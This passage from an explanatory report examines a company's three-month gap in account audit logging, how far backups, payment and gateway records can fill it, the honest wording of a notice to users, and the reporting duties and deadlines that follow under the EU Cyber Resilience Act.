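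| Gateway | Time, source address, route and result of each request | Usually the account, or what changed | 30 August to 28 September |
| Weekly database backups | Passwords and addresses that differ between two backups | Who changed them, or who read them | All 90 days |
| Cloud provider's log | Changes to servers, permissions and credentials | What users did inside the application | All 90 days |
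| Payments | Amount, time and recipient of each transfer | Whether the account's owner made it | All 90 days |

The control was missing from 1 July to 28 September, but the gateway records cover only the last 30 days, so the team can't examine requests from the first 60 days, 1 July to 29 August. The other sources fill only part of that gap. For example, the team can look for accounts where the password changed between two backups and money then went to a new recipient, and ask the owners whether they made the transfer. But if someone logged in, read a user's profile and changed nothing, only the deleted gateway records would have shown it.

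Any events the team reconstructs belong in a separate file that names their sources. If someone added them to the audit log, a later investigator could mistake an inference for an original record.

A short calculation with made-up numbers shows how little a clean search of the gateway records may prove. Suppose the team thinks there is a 10% chance that someone misused an account once during the 90 days, with every day equally likely. Suppose also that the gateway records would reveal such misuse 60% of the time if they covered the right day. They cover a third of the days, so the search would find the misuse, if it happened, with probability:

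1/3 × 0.6 = 0.2

If the search finds nothing, the probability that misuse happened anyway is:

(0.1 × 0.8) / (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9) ≈ 0.08

The search has lowered the estimate only from 10% to 8%. If the gateway had kept records for all 90 days, a clean search would have lowered it to about 4%. A clean search of a complete audit log that revealed 95% of misuse would have lowered it to about 0.6%. These results depend heavily on the invented 10%, but whatever the starting estimate, a clean search lowers it little if the search was unlikely to detect misuse.

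### What to tell users

If the searches find nothing, the company can truthfully tell its users something like this:

> From 1 July to 28 September 2026, our account service did not record logins, password changes or other account activity. We resumed recording on 29 September and now test it every night. We checked payments and weekly database backups for the whole period, and network records from 30 August, and found no sign of misuse. These checks can't detect everything, and we no longer have network records from before 30 August. Please check your profile and your transfers since 1 July, and tell us about anything you don't recognise.

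The company doesn't know enough to say "No accounts were affected." "We have no evidence of misuse" would be true but misleading on its own, because users would probably assume the company had complete records to check. If the team later finds a suspicious transfer, it should correct the statement and contact the affected user directly.

### Reporting duties in the European Union

Since 11 September 2026, the European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) has required manufacturers to report certain security problems in products with digital elements, which include software. According to ENISA's *CRA Single Reporting Platform Factsheet* (2026), the duty falls on manufacturers and, to a lesser extent, on organisations that support open-source software, although NCSC Ireland's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* describes it as applying to "all entities".

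The account service is probably covered if the company offers its mobile app commercially in the EU. The Act treats a remote service as part of a product if the manufacturer is responsible for the service's software and the product needs the service for one of its functions. The Act doesn't cover a website that supports no such product, so the same omission could be reportable at one company and not at another.

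Finding a missing control doesn't automatically create a duty to report it. In *CRA reporting obligations*, the law firm Addleshaw Goddard explains that even a serious vulnerability becomes reportable only when there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor has exploited it. A report from well-meaning researchers, like Wiz's, would not normally count as such evidence.

Manufacturers must also report severe incidents. The European Union's text includes both incidents that harm a product's ability to protect data and incidents "capable of" doing so, but the firm's description mentions only the first kind. A missing audit log with no sign of an attack seems closer to a vulnerability than to an incident, but the wording is broad enough that the company should ask a lawyer before deciding not to report.

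| Report | Actively exploited vulnerability | Severe incident |
|---|---|---|
| Early warning | Within 24 hours of becoming aware | Within 24 hours of becoming aware |
| Fuller notification | Within 72 hours of becoming aware | Within 72 hours of becoming aware |
| Final report | Within 14 days of a fix or workaround becoming available | Within a month of the fuller notification |

Suppose the missing control had been the ownership check. The company fixed the gap on 29 September and confirmed at 10:00 on 2 October that an attacker had used it to edit other people's profiles. The early warning would be due by 10:00 on 3 October, the fuller notification by 10:00 on 5 October and the final report by 13 October. The company would also have to inform the affected users.

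A company without audit logs is less likely to find the evidence that would oblige it to report under these rules. It can still report a vulnerability or a near miss voluntarily, and under the Act doing so creates no additional obligations.

Other laws may apply to the same event. Addleshaw Goddard notes that the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, gives companies 72 hours to notify the authorities of a personal data breach. If the example company counts as a financial entity, it must report a major technical incident within four hours of classifying it as major, and no later than 24 hours after becoming aware of it. Failing to report under the Cyber Resilience Act can lead to a fine of up to €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

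The company should write down when it became aware of a problem. Under the European Commission's guidance, a company becomes aware when an initial assessment gives it a reasonable degree of certainty. According to cyberresilienceact.eu's *On 27 July 2026, the Commission Published Its First Official Guidance* (2026), an unofficial guide, that guidance isn't binding and the EU's reporting platform doesn't yet record when a company became aware. Addleshaw Goddard also advises recording the reasons for each decision, including a decision not to report.
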